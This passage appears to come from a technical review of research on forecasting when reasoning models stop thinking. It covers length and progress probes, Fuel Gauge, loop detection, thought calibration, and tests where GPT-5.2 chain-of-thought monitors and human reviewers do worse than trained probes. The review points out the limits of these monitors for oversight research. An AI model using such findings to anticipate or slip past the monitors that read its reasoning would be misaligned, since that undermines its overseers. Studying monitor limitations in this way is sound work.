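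Much of the per-token probe's accuracy may come from tracking how far along the response is. Merzouk and colleagues trained a control probe on labels shuffled within each response, so it could learn how long a response was but not where a token stood in it. On Llama's GSM8K responses, the control's error was 68 tokens, compared with 70 for always predicting the median, so knowing the overall length helped little without knowing the position. The probe trained on correct labels had an error of 34.5 tokens in the same run.

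### The jump at "Wait"

Unlike a countdown, a per-token forecast can rise when the response turns out to need more work. Merzouk and colleagues looked for such rises at the word "Wait", which they took as a sign that the model was retracting something. Llama never wrote "Wait" in its GSM8K test responses, so they switched to Qwen3-4B, which wrote it 55 times across 45 of its 1,287 responses.

In one response, chosen as an illustration, the model wrote that someone was 25 years old. The probe's forecast had fallen to 7 remaining tokens by the end of that sentence, then rose to 71 at the paragraph break. The model next wrote "Wait", and the forecast jumped to 277. It stayed between 194 and 271 for the next six tokens, in which the model wrote that this could not be right. The response had about 800 tokens left, so the forecast moved in the right direction but remained far too low.

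Across the 55 cases of "Wait", the forecast rose by an average of 72.8 tokens, while at comparison tokens it fell by an average of 0.7. The researchers drew the comparison tokens from other responses, at similar positions and with similar forecasting errors. The forecast rose at 95% of the "Wait" tokens and 48% of the comparison tokens. Of the 7,938 different tokens in the responses, "Wait" had the largest average rise.

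This jump could reflect an internal signal that the model has more work to do, but Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation. In the training data, "Wait" tends to come before long stretches of further text, so a probe could learn to add 70 tokens whenever it detects that word, whether or not the model was about to do more work. The comparison tokens were other words, so they can't rule this out.

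In a separate test on the same model, Merzouk and colleagues trained a probe on each layer. The probe on the embedding layer, where the vector depends only on the current token, did badly. Errors fell through the middle third of the network and then levelled off. The probe's overall accuracy therefore depends on more than the identity of the current word, but the jump at one particular word might not. A better test would compare occurrences of "Wait" with one another. If the forecast rose more before long corrections than before brief ones, the activations would contain information beyond the word itself.

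### Progress through a trace

Long traces pose a problem for probes that forecast tokens directly, since lengths range from a few hundred to tens of thousands and the longest traces dominate the fit. Several groups have instead predicted progress, the fraction of the trace already written. If the model has written $k$ tokens and the estimated progress is $\hat p$, the forecast of the remaining length is

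$$k \cdot \frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}$$

Small errors in estimated progress change the forecast much more at the start of a trace than near the end. At token 1,000, an estimate of 10% progress implies that 9,000 tokens remain, while 5% implies 19,000. At token 9,000, estimates of 90% and 85% imply that 1,000 and about 1,600 tokens remain, respectively.

In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) trained a linear probe to predict progress through the reasoning from last-layer activations in two of DeepSeek's R1-trained models. They called the probe's weights a thinking progress vector. The forecasts were noisy from token to token but followed the true progress on average, and smoothing them produced a usable progress bar. A nonlinear probe did no better. A recurrent network, which reads the activations in order and keeps a memory, had lower errors than the linear probe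 on both MATH problems and GSM8K problems, a kind it had not trained on.

The experiment was small, with 30 problems per dataset and five responses to each, so about six problems were left for testing. All the predictors compared also used activations as input. A recurrent network can count tokens as it processes them, and counting alone would help it produce a smooth, rising progress bar. Testing whether the activations contain more than a token count requires a baseline that is given only the count.

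#### Running out of fuel

*Fuel Gauge* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) included baselines of this kind. Its method also forecasts length from progress, for models that take images and video as well as text. A tiny network reads the activations of the latest eight tokens at one layer and outputs a "fuel level", which should fall steadily from 1 at the start of thinking to 0 at the end. The method fits a straight line through all the readings so far, fixed at 1 for the first token, and extends it to zero. If the line has slope $m$, the predicted total length is $-1/m$. For example, if the line has dropped to 0.8 after 2,000 tokens, the predicted total is 10,000 tokens.

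They trained the network on only 200 traces from general-knowledge questions and tested it on harder questions. They scored the forecasts by dividing the total error by the total true length. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, this relative error was 0.32 for Qwen3-4B and 0.27 for Qwen3-8B. Always guessing the mean length gave 0.57 and 0.50. A network of the same design that forecast length directly gave 0.49 and 0.58, and hardly changed its forecast after thousands of tokens. Predicting a fraction probably transfers better because progress runs from 0 to 1 on every task, however long the traces are.

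The gap was widest on questions about short videos, where Fuel Gauge had a relative error of 0.45 to 0.50 and the mean-length baseline had one of 3.2 to 7.4. But this baseline is too weak for the comparison to be informative, since forecasting zero tokens every time would give an error of only 1. The predictors for this test were trained on image questions, which produce much longer traces. A median taken from the video traces, like the one Merzouk and colleagues used, would have been a much stronger baseline.

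Yang and colleagues also tried using the stopping probability itself as a gauge, but it failed because it stays near zero until the model is about to stop. Its error was 0.5, which is the mean absolute error of a constant reading of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. If the other fuel-level errors are on the same scale, a constant reading of 0.5 would have an error of 0.25. Fuel Gauge is clearly better than that, with errors of 0.12 to 0.16, but readings derived from the mean length are not, with errors of 0.25 to 0.40.

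The method can't forecast length well at the start of a trace. The first reading should be 1 whether the trace will run for 500 tokens or 50,000, so the forecast depends entirely on how fast the level falls. After 100 tokens of a 10,000-token trace, the level should have fallen by one percentage point, which is small next to a typical reading error of 12 to 16 points. Fitting a line through many readings averages out some of the noise, but a useful forecast is still possible only later in the trace. Fuel Gauge is therefore weak evidence for Yang and colleagues' further claim that the question alone determines a predictable length.

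They also describe thinking as a Bernoulli process, in which every token has the same chance of being the last. If that were literally true, no gauge of the tokens left could work, because the expected number would never change. With a stopping probability of 1 in 5,000, it would be 5,000 at the start and still 5,000 after the model had written 20,000 tokens. For the expected number to fall, the chance of stopping must change as the trace goes on.

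Even rough forecasts can help the software that serves a model reserve memory as a trace grows. A standard system reserves space for 16 tokens at a time. Yang and colleagues instead reserved the predicted amount, which cut the number of reservations per trace from 533 to 40 for Qwen3-8B on GPQA-Diamond. Reserving larger blocks would achieve part of this reduction without a forecast, but would leave more memory unused.

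#### Token counts as a rival

Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) made the most careful comparison with token counts in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*. They collected traces on about 25,000 mathematics questions from each of three small reasoning models, divided every trace into ten equal parts, and trained linear probes to predict which part a token came from. The best probe for Qwen3-4B was right 36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and missed by 1.1 parts on average. Adding the activations from the question gave no consistent improvement.

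The researchers had trained these probes only on traces of up to 16,000 tokens. On longer traces, the Qwen3-4B probe's accuracy fell to 21%, with an average miss of 2.0 parts. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, the average miss was about 3 parts, which is worse than always guessing the middle (2.5). We would expect this if the probes' predictions depend partly on how the token count compares with the lengths of the training traces. At token 15,000, such a probe would predict that the trace was nearly finished, even if another 15,000 tokens remained.

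Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also trained the models to report their progress as percentages inserted at intervals in the trace. A model could continue the pattern of its earlier reports instead of estimating its progress, so in one version of the training they hid up to half of the earlier reports at random. Qwen3-4B trained this way gave the best result, an average error of 0.161 on mathematics problems, compared with 0.238 for the best baseline that used only the token count and the average trace length. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, did worse than the same kind of baseline, with an error of 0.281 against 0.226.

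Another baseline calculated the total length implied by the model's previous report and counted forward from there. For the best Qwen3-4B model, this baseline's error was 0.168, almost as low as the reports' own error. Each new report therefore added little information to the one before, although the model may already have had a good deal of information by its first reports.

On logic and spatial puzzles from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the same model's reports had a slightly lower error, 0.157. But a baseline that divided the token count by the median length for each type of puzzle had an error of only 0.061. With Qwen3-0.6B, the baseline's error was as low as 0.008, so nearly all traces on a given type of puzzle must have had the same length. The models solved almost none of these puzzles and may have kept generating until they reached a limit. The error of 0.157 therefore doesn't show that the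 skill carried over from mathematics.

To measure how much of the error is unavoidable, Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues continued each of 3,000 prefixes per model eight times. For Qwen3-4B, the true progress implied by the eight continuations differed from their average by only 0.027. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the 0.161 error, because the prefixes came from an easier mix of problems and from the model before it had learned to write reports. Still, it is so much smaller that randomness in sampling probably explains only a small part of the error.

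Halfway through a 10,000-token trace, an error of 0.027 would put the remaining length between about 4,500 and 5,600 tokens, while an error of 0.161 would put it between about 2,600 and 9,700. The linear probes' predictions for DeepScaleR were much less certain in the middle of a trace than near its beginning or end.

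## Predicting whether thinking will end soon, or end at all

Forecasts of remaining length are imprecise in the middle of a trace, but scheduling requests or cutting off a runaway trace may need only a yes-or-no prediction. Researchers have been far more successful at predicting whether a trace will end soon than whether it will end at all.

### A test built from false endings

Ivanova and colleagues included predicting whether thinking is about to end among nine tasks meant to be hard for anyone who only reads the trace. Given a prefix of a Qwen3-32B trace, the predictor must determine whether the closing tag will appear within the next 100 tokens.

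Predicting whether thinking will end soon would be easy at most positions, since a model in the middle of a calculation is not about to stop, so the researchers used only positions where stopping is plausible. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 mark every passage in which Qwen states a final answer, and they cut the trace just before one of these passages. In the ice-cream problem, Qwen arrived at 16 repeatedly, so its trace could be cut in many places, but thinking ends after only one of these statements. In effect, the predictor has to determine whether the next statement of the answer will be the last.

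To label a prefix, the researchers continued it 50 times and recorded where the closing tag first appeared:

- The label is "yes" if the tag came 20 to 60 tokens after the cut in at least 45 of the 50 continuations.
- The label is "no" if the tag came more than 200 tokens after the cut, or never, in at least 45 of them.
- The researchers discarded all other prefixes.

The lower limit of 20 tokens excludes prefixes where Qwen has almost finished. If a trace had several "yes" prefixes, the researchers kept the one whose continuations took longest to stop, because the end is least obvious there. After they balanced the two labels by prefix length and question, the test set had 58 prefixes, drawn from a pool of 80 mathematics questions.

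Labelling tens of thousands of training prefixes this way would have taken far too much computing time, so the researchers used finished traces, in which the position of the closing tag is already known. They cut the traces 25 to 55 tokens before the tag for a "yes" and at least 300 tokens before it for a "no". Each training label therefore reflects a single run.

### One test set and two training sets

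Ivanova and colleagues tested out-of-distribution performance by changing the training data and keeping the test set fixed, whereas researchers normally train a predictor on one kind of problem and test it on another. They trained two versions of each predictor, one on 46,160 prefixes from 36 mathematics and logic questions, and the other on the same number of prefixes split equally among varied reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard), ethical dilemmas (Daily Dilemmas), graduate-level chemistry (GPQA) and reading comprehension (RACE). They then tested both versions on the same 58 mathematics prefixes.

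The researchers chose this design because each test prefix needs 50 continuations and so takes much more compute than a training prefix. They have since said they would not choose it again, and they plan to rerun the experiment with shared training data and separate test sets.

Both versions use the same test set, so a difference between their scores can't come from one test being harder. But the design only measures transfer to mathematics, so it doesn't test whether a probe trained on mathematics would work on chemistry or ethics.

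The two training sets differ in variety as well as subject. The mathematics set has almost 1,300 prefixes per question, so a classifier trained on it can learn many details of its 36 questions that don't help on new ones. Two of the methods tested did better after training on the other subjects than after training on mathematics, which Ivanova and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of that data. So the version of this task labelled out-of-distribution is not always the harder one.

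### Probes succeed and monitors expect the end

The researchers tested a linear probe, an attention probe and a probe that first passes the activations through a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. The third probe uses each feature's highest value in the prefix.

All three had an AUC above 0.90 when trained on the other subjects.

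The LLM monitors did much worse. The researchers tested four versions, all using GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort to read the prefixes. Zero-shot monitors got only a description of the task, while few-shot monitors also got a handful of labelled examples. Each kind had a binary version, which answered yes or no, and a confidence version, which gave a score from 0 to 100. The researchers used small validation sets of mathematics or chemistry prefixes to choose the score threshold for a "yes" and to supply the few-shot examples.

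Half of the test prefixes are true endings, so a monitor that answers "yes" on more than half of the prefixes must get some wrong. If it answers "yes" at a rate $r$ of at least 0.5, its g-mean² is at most $2(1-r)$, which it reaches only if it identifies every true ending. The table gives this limit in brackets.

| Monitor | "Yes" rate, mathematics validation set | "Yes" rate, chemistry validation set |
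|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, confidence | 76% (0.48) | 93% (0.14) |
| Few-shot, confidence | 67% (0.66) | 93% (0.14) |
| Zero-shot, binary | 97% (0.06) | same, as it uses no validation data |
| Few-shot, binary | 100% (0) | 100% (0) |

With chemistry as the validation set, every monitor scored below 0.25, which random guessing can reach. Part of this failure comes from the thresholds. A zero-shot monitor sees no examples, so changing the validation set can change only its threshold, but this was enough to move its rate of "yes" answers from 76% to 93%. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, and it was still only 0.60 to 0.62 for the confidence monitors in the mathematics version.

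A reader would understandably expect the thinking to end, because in every prefix Qwen is about to state an answer, often one it has already checked. Whether it then stops or writes "But wait" depends less on the mathematics than on Qwen's habits, which GPT-5.2 had little chance to learn. Ivanova and colleagues tried several prompts to remove the bias towards "yes", but none worked. They leave open the possibility that another monitor could do the task, since they tried only one model at one level of effort.

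### Is the signal in the text?

The probes' success might suggest that the activations contain a sign of the coming end that the text lacks. A much simpler classifier makes this doubtful. It uses TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), an old method from search engines that reduces a text to a list of word weights. In its basic form, if a word appears $n$ times in a prefix, and $N_w$ of the $N$ training prefixes contain it, its weight is

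$$n \cdot \log\frac{N}{N_w}$$

A word found in every prefix gets a weight of zero, and rarer words get larger weights. A logistic regression, a linear predictor that outputs a probability, then learns which words predict a "yes". This classifier has no access to activations and ignores word order, but it also beat every GPT-5.2 monitor by a wide margin.

So at least part of the signal is in the words of the trace, and GPT-5.2 didn't detect it from the same text. The likely explanation is that the probes and the word-frequency classifier learned from 46,160 labelled examples of how Qwen's traces continue, while the monitors had a handful at most. Prefix length can't explain the difference, because the researchers balanced the test set for length. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge the advantage of the extra training data and don't conclude that probes are better than language models at monitoring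 in general.

Qwen computes its activations from the question and the prefix, so they can't contain anything that is missing from that text. They may still make some information much easier to extract. To measure that benefit, we would have to compare a probe with an equally well-trained text classifier, such as a language model fine-tuned on the same 46,160 prefixes. A word-frequency classifier is very crude, so even a large gap between it and the probes would not show how much the activations help.

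Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, made a comparison of this kind for how often a reasoning model will repeat its answer when asked the same question again. They ran each question ten times, then trained a copy of the reasoning model to read one trace and its answer and predict how many of the other runs agreed. Ivanova's group mentions concurrent work by Levy and others on a task similar to theirs, which is probably the same project, though neither of the two forecasts in this paper is that task.

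For Qwen3.5-2B, these predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the true rates. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read the same traces without any training and reached only 0.22 and 0.27. Levy and colleagues call this naive reading, meaning the reader understands the English but has not learned the patterns of the model that wrote the trace.

They then varied the forecaster for another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, to find out what its accuracy depended on:

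| Forecaster | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Copy of the reasoning model, fully trained | 0.568 |
| Same network design, starting from random weights | 0.477 |
| Small predictor on the unchanged model's activations | 0.475 |
| Copy of the model that sees the question and answer but no trace | 0.316 |

The network with random starting weights, trained only on the text of the traces and their labels, made this forecast as well as a predictor trained on the reasoning model's own activations. Starting from the model's weights did help when the researchers trained the whole network. We can't assume the same holds for predicting when thinking will stop, but the result shows that a probe beating an untrained monitor is poor evidence that the activations contain information missing from the text.

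A test of whether a trace is looping without making progress supports the same conclusion. *Speculative Probing* (2026) reports that trained probes were right about 87% to 89% of the time on a balanced test of 200 traces, compared with 51.5% for GPT-5.4-mini without examples. Here the text must have contained the information, because a larger model, GPT-5.4, labeled the traces by reading them. The probes also had no access to the internals of Qwen3.5-Plus, the model that wrote the traces. They used the activations of a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, as it processed the text.

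Giving the monitors better prompts, or replacing them with human readers, doesn't reliably improve predictions. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, a 2026 workshop paper on the nine-task testbed, reports that human reviewers and monitors with optimised prompts often did no better than chance. Like the monitors, the human reviewers were presumably naive readers, since few people have studied thousands of Qwen's traces. The paper also tested an LLM agent with tools for examining the model's internals. Trained classifiers, the agent and the monitors each did best on some tasks, and a combination of all the methods beat the human reviewers on six of seven. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, another 2026 workshop paper, by Ivanova's group, covers five tasks, including this one. It likewise found that methods trained on a specific task can do well, while standard monitors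 generalise poorly.

### How much the 58 prefixes can show

With only 58 prefixes, 29 true endings and 29 false ones, the standard error is about 0.04 for an AUC of 0.90 and about 0.08 for an AUC near 0.5. The monitors' AUCs of 0.60 to 0.62 are therefore compatible with guessing, and small differences between the three kinds of probe mean little. Several prefixes may come from the same question, which would make the true uncertainty somewhat larger. Still, the gap of almost 0.3 between probes and monitors is too large to be sampling error.

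Discarding the ambiguous prefixes makes the task easier than it would be in practice. If Qwen has a 90% chance of stopping 20 to 60 tokens after a cut, the prefix has a 62% chance of passing the rule that at least 45 of the 50 continuations must agree. If the chance of stopping is 80%, the prefix has only about a 5% chance of passing. Qwen's behaviour is therefore close to certain for almost every prefix in the test. This makes the labels reliable, but a probe would score lower on a set that included prefixes where Qwen is as likely to stop as to continue. The rule also discards some clear cases, such as a prefix from which Qwen always stops after 80 tokens.

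Running a probe along a whole trace would be harder still, because each false ending can trigger a false alarm. Even a good probe might wrongly predict the end at one false ending in ten. In a trace with about 13 false endings, like the one for the ice-cream problem, that probe would raise at least one false alarm about 75% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{13}$), if its errors were independent.

The probes must have learned to recognise something more specific than an approaching answer. The "no" prefixes used for training could stop anywhere at least 300 tokens before the end, so many of them presumably stop in the middle of a calculation. In the test, every prefix stops just before an answer, so a probe that had only learned to recognise an approaching answer would have given high scores to true and false endings alike.

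However, the test shows only that the end is predictable 20 to 60 tokens, or a sentence or two, in advance. A closing statement of the answer is about that long, so the probes may be detecting that Qwen has already started to conclude. The test doesn't address whether the end is predictable earlier.

### Traces that never finish

Predicting whether a trace will finish at all could save much more computing time. In *Token Budget Saturation*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. They gave it 200 problems from past AIME competitions, with a cap of 10,000 tokens per problem. It finished thinking on 113 of them and got 96.5% of those right. It reached the cap on the other 87 and got 11.5% of those right. The unfinished traces were 43.5% of the total but used about 65% of the tokens, because the finished ones averaged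 about 4,100 tokens.

The researchers then ran the 200 problems again and recorded activations during the first 300 tokens of each trace. This time 124 traces (62%) finished. They attribute the difference to normal sampling variability, but both runs used the same problems and the software always took the most likely token, so nothing was sampled. Rounding differences in the computation are a more likely cause, since they can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, after which the traces diverge. If so, the outcome of at least 11 problems depended on differences so small that an early forecast could hardly have detected them.

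Oladri and colleagues trained a linear probe on each of the model's 28 layers to predict, from the activations at token 150, whether the trace would finish. The best probe had an AUC of 0.608, with a standard deviation of 0.080 across five splits of the data. The probes on the first and last layers had AUCs of about 0.54.

They also compared a probe on a middle layer with a behavioural baseline that used only the model's uncertainty about the next token, the amount of repeated phrasing and the token count. At nine points between tokens 50 and 300, the baseline's AUC ranged from 0.533 to 0.595 and the probe's from 0.561 to 0.615. The probe's AUC was higher at eight of the nine points and 0.035 higher on average across all nine, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.063$).

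Even these modest scores are probably too high. Whenever an AUC came out below 0.5, the researchers replaced it with 1 minus the AUC, so that 0.45 became 0.55. But these probes learned from labelled examples, so a score below 0.5 is a failure. The adjustment would make sense for a method that can't tell which of two groups is which. A useless predictor would score about 0.53 on average if the researchers adjusted the mean of the five splits, and about 0.58 if they adjusted each split. Most of the baseline's scores, and some of the probe's, fall within that range. Picking the best of 28 layers on the same data raises the top score further.

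Difficulty is a better predictor than the probe. AIME problems generally get harder from number 1 to number 15. In the first run, problems 11 to 15 accounted for 41 of the 87 unfinished traces but only 18 of the 113 finished ones. Predicting that these problems will not finish and that all others will gives an AUC of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{41}{87} + \frac{95}{113}\right) \approx 0.66$$

which is higher than that of the best layer. Oladri and colleagues argue that difficulty explains little, because a problem's number accounts for less than 19% of the variation in whether traces finish. But the probe seems to account for even less, and what it detects may itself be difficulty. Its accuracy did not improve between token 50 and token 300, which is what we would expect if it relied on the question and not on signs that the reasoning was going wrong.

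An AUC of 0.608 is too low to act on. If the scores of finished and unfinished traces followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that stopped half of the 76 unfinished traces in the second run would also stop 43 of the 124 that would have finished, most of them with a correct answer.

A larger experiment might find a stronger signal, because each activation vector has 3,584 numbers and the researchers had only 200 traces to train and test on. Always taking the most likely token may also have caused some of the failures. DeepSeek advises against this for its R1 models because it can cause endless repetition, and recommends a temperature of about 0.6. Some of the unfinished traces might also have ended if the cap had been higher.

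### Detection and early warning

A predictor can have a nearly perfect AUC on runaway responses and still be useless for stopping them early. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (*Detection Is Not Early Warning*, 2026) showed this with three ordinary chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Apertus, Llama-3.1 and Mistral. They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts, with a cap of 4,096 tokens per response, and looked for responses that fell into a repetitive loop and stayed in it until the cap. A language model marked the first token of each loop, and human reviewers then checked every response in the test data that had hit the cap.

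By this definition, every looping response reaches the cap, and hardly any others do. The researchers therefore included a rule that raises an alarm only when a response hits the cap. Its AUC rounded to 0.999 or higher on all three models, but the loop had typically been running for about 3,000 tokens or more before the alarm.

Standard scoring misses this problem because it gives each response the highest score of any of its tokens, regardless of position. A looping response has more chances of a high score because it has 4,096 tokens and most others have fewer. As a result, even random alarms had an AUC of 0.88 to 0.90 under this method.

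De Negri and colleagues propose measuring the timing of alarms instead. They set each predictor's threshold on validation data so that the predictor raises an alarm on at most 5% of the healthy responses. They then check whether the first alarm in a looping response comes before the loop begins. The table compares the cap rule and random alarms with linear probes trained to raise an alarm from 256 tokens before the loop onwards.

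| Model | AUC, cap rule | AUC, probe | First alarm before the loop: cap rule | First alarm before the loop: random | First alarm before the loop: probe | Probe's median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0% | 25% | 66% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0% | 34% | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0% | 17% | 26% | 108 tokens after |

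The probes flagged most loops before they started on Apertus and Llama, but on Mistral they mostly detected loops that had already started. AUC would not have revealed this difference, and it was also a poor way to choose between probes. Among 27 probes trained on Apertus, the ranking by AUC agreed only weakly with the ranking by how many of the 256 tokens before a loop each probe flagged.

Rules based on repetition in the text or on the model's confidence in its next token gave warning little more often than random alarms, and in several cases less often. This is expected because both signs appear only once the text has begun to repeat. But these rules were not trained beyond the choice of a few settings, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one between probes and monitors. A classifier trained on the text might have found earlier signs.

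The probes may also be relying partly on length. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually start after a healthy response would have ended, so a probe could do fairly well by raising an alarm whenever a response runs unusually long. The probes did flag more tokens in healthy responses as they grew longer. On prompts from two sources not used in training, the share of first alarms that came before the loop dropped to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral.

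False alarms would limit the practical use of even the best of these probes. The Apertus test data contained 116 looping responses and roughly 3,500 healthy ones. The probe gave early warning of about 76 loops but also raised an alarm on 5.6% of the healthy responses, or nearly 200. If the software stopped a response at every alarm, it would cut off more than two healthy responses for each loop it prevented.

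The forecasts by Oladri and colleagues avoid the timing problem because they use only the first 300 tokens of traces that run for thousands. Their AUC of 0.608 is therefore a better measure of early warning than an AUC of 0.999 for a complete response. The two studies tested different kinds of model, but their results are compatible. Signs of a loop could appear a few hundred tokens before it starts and still be absent at token 150, when the loop may be thousands of tokens away.

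## Whether predictors work on new kinds of problem

A predictor that does well on the kind of problem it was trained on may have picked up cues that exist only there. New data can differ from the training data in several ways:

- The subject may change, for example from mathematics to chemistry. Most published transfer tests are of this kind.
- The traces may be longer. The progress probes of Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues, trained on traces of up to 16,000 tokens, became much less accurate beyond that length.
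- The sampling settings may change. A forecast fitted at one temperature could be wrong at another, even for the same model and question. Researchers have hardly tested this.
- The model may change. Researchers have hardly tested this either.

One test often mixes several of these. Moving from grade-school to competition mathematics, for instance, makes the problems harder and the traces longer.

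### Ranking and scale

On new data, a predictor may no longer rank cases correctly, or it may rank them correctly but give scores that are too high or too low. Suppose a probe predicts whether thinking will end soon, and its developers set the threshold for a "yes" at 0.5 because that worked on mathematics. The table gives invented scores for four prefixes from mathematics and shows two ways the probe could go wrong on chemistry.

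| | Scores when thinking ends soon | Scores when it continues | AUC | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chemistry, wrong scale | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chemistry, ranking lost | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The probe on the wrong scale scores worse on g-mean² than the useless one. But lowering the first probe's threshold to 0.25 would make it perfect, while no threshold would help the useless one. A few labelled chemistry prefixes would be enough to find the right threshold.

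Something similar happened in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026), which used a linear probe to stop a model when a question was ill-posed. On two familiar datasets, the probe for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model caught 33% and 39% of the ill-posed questions and wrongly stopped the model on 6% and 5% of the well-posed ones. On two new datasets, it caught 87% and 93% but wrongly stopped the model on 38% and 35%. Both rates rose, so the scores must have shifted upwards relative to the threshold. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these rates imply an AUC of 0.78 and 0.84 on the familiar datasets and 0.84 and 0.91 on the new ones. The probe therefore probably ranked ill-posed questions above well-posed ones as reliably as before, even though it wrongly stopped the model more often.

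A threshold set on one dataset sometimes works on another. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) moved a correctness probe and its threshold between two mathematics datasets of very different difficulty and lost little accuracy.

### Length probes across seven datasets

Merzouk and colleagues tested whether their probes, which predict the remaining length at each token, transfer between datasets. For each of three chat models, they trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on the others. They counted a transfer as successful if the probe's average error was lower than the error from always predicting the new dataset's median.

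Probes trained on natural-language datasets succeeded in 29 of 44 cases. Probes trained on the two artificial counting tasks succeeded in only 2 of 28, both when transferring from counting up to counting down, and failed in all 22 transfers to natural language.

The table shows the average error, in tokens, of one of the better probes. Merzouk and colleagues trained it on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to OpenThoughts-1k, the dataset of long reasoning problems.

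| Tested on | Always predicting the median | Probe trained on OpenThoughts-1k | Probe trained on the dataset itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 118 | 100 | 35 |
| Counting down | 118 | 101 | 4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 172 | 133 | 122 |
| GSM8K | 70 | 108 | 39 |

The three successes differ greatly in size. On MMLU-Pro, the transferred probe achieved 77% of the improvement of a probe trained on MMLU-Pro, while on counting down it achieved 15%. The count of 29 also includes a case that succeeded by 0.3 tokens.

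GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics dataset, was the hardest target. Probes trained on other natural-language datasets succeeded on it in only 2 of 6 cases, compared with 27 of 38 on all other targets. The problem may be scale. GSM8K responses are short and similar in length, so always predicting the median is off by only 70 tokens for Llama. A probe trained on longer responses could rank every GSM8K position perfectly and still fail because it predicted 100 tokens too many each time. For Olmo, whose GSM8K responses vary more, two of the probes failed by only 5 and 6 tokens. Average error combines ranking and scale, so these results can't show whether scale is the cause.

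Merzouk and colleagues suggest why the probes trained on counting failed. The number in the prompt fixes the length in those tasks, so a probe can use anything in the activations that correlates with that number, even if it is unrelated to length in other tasks. Natural-language datasets contain many kinds of prompt, so a probe trained on them has to use a signal that predicts length across all of them.

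The results for the probe trained on counting down support this explanation. When a model counts down, the number it has just written equals how many numbers are left, so a probe can succeed by reading off that number. When the model counts up, the number is instead how many it has already written. A probe that only read off the current number would then be wrong by about 200 tokens on average, if each number takes two tokens. The probe for Llama was wrong by 184, much worse than always predicting the median.

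A constant prediction is fairly easy to beat, though, and Merzouk and colleagues did not compare the transferred probes with a countdown or a token count.

### Thought calibration

Stopping a model early requires a threshold as well as a good ranking. In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) choose the threshold using a procedure with a statistical guarantee. They try to find the point where a model could stop without loss, rather than where it would stop by itself.

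The method divides a trace into steps at paragraph breaks near words like "wait" and "but", and averages the last layer's activations over each step. After every step, a linear probe estimates one of three things:

- whether the model would answer correctly if it stopped now
- whether it would give the same answer as at the end of the full trace
- whether the latest step attempts an answer without adding anything new

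In one trace, the model first reached the right answer at step 38 of 48. The second probe's estimate rose from 0.34 to 0.72 at that step, fell to 0.48 as the model rechecked its work, and rose to 0.985 when the model reached the same answer again at step 41.

The software stops the trace when the estimate, averaged over ten steps, reaches a threshold $\lambda$. A low threshold saves more tokens but makes more mistakes. To choose one, Wu and colleagues set a tolerated error rate $\varepsilon$ and try a list of thresholds on a separate set of $n$ calibration traces, starting with the most cautious. If $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the observed error rate at a threshold, they calculate

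$$p_\lambda = P\bigl(\text{Binomial}(n, \varepsilon) \le n\hat R(\lambda)\bigr)$$

This is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were $\varepsilon$. If that chance is at most $\varepsilon$, the threshold passes and they try the next lower one. At the first failure, they go back to the last threshold that passed.

With 450 calibration traces and a tolerated error rate of 10%, a barely acceptable threshold would produce 45 errors on average. To pass, a threshold must produce no more than 36. (This treats each trace as right or wrong, whereas Wu and colleagues measure how far the probe's estimate was from the outcome.) The margin protects against a calibration set that happens to be easy, but not against new questions from a different source, because the guarantee covers only data like the calibration set.

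Wu and colleagues trained and calibrated the probes on s1K-1.1, a collection of 1,000 difficult mathematics and science questions. On 50 held-out questions from the same collection, the method cut thinking tokens by up to 60% with little effect on accuracy, for three reasoning models of 32 to 70 billion parameters. They then tested the probes for one of these models on three new datasets, AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500, where the largest cut was 20%. The method did better than a fixed token budget on the first two datasets and about as well on MATH-500.

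The fall from 60% to 20% depends both on how well the probe transfers and on how much unnecessary thinking each dataset contains. To separate these effects, we would need to know how much a probe trained on AIME or GPQA questions could have saved. The 60% figure is also rough, because an accuracy near one half measured on 50 questions has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

The probe for an unchanged answer transferred better to new datasets than the probe for a correct answer, although only the correctness probe had learned from the right answers. It also generally stayed within the tolerated error rate on the new datasets, while the correctness probe was overconfident. The correctness probe was already overconfident on s1K, which Wu and colleagues attribute to test questions that the model could not solve at all. The probe for an unchanged answer doesn't have this problem, because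 a model can settle on an answer even when it can't find the right one.

### A less favourable replication

The method did much worse in a larger test by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (November 2026). They retrained the probes for five newer open-weight models, using MATH problems and AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, and set the tolerated error rate to 5%. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with letting the model finish thinking.

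| Model | Mathematics and science | Code | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
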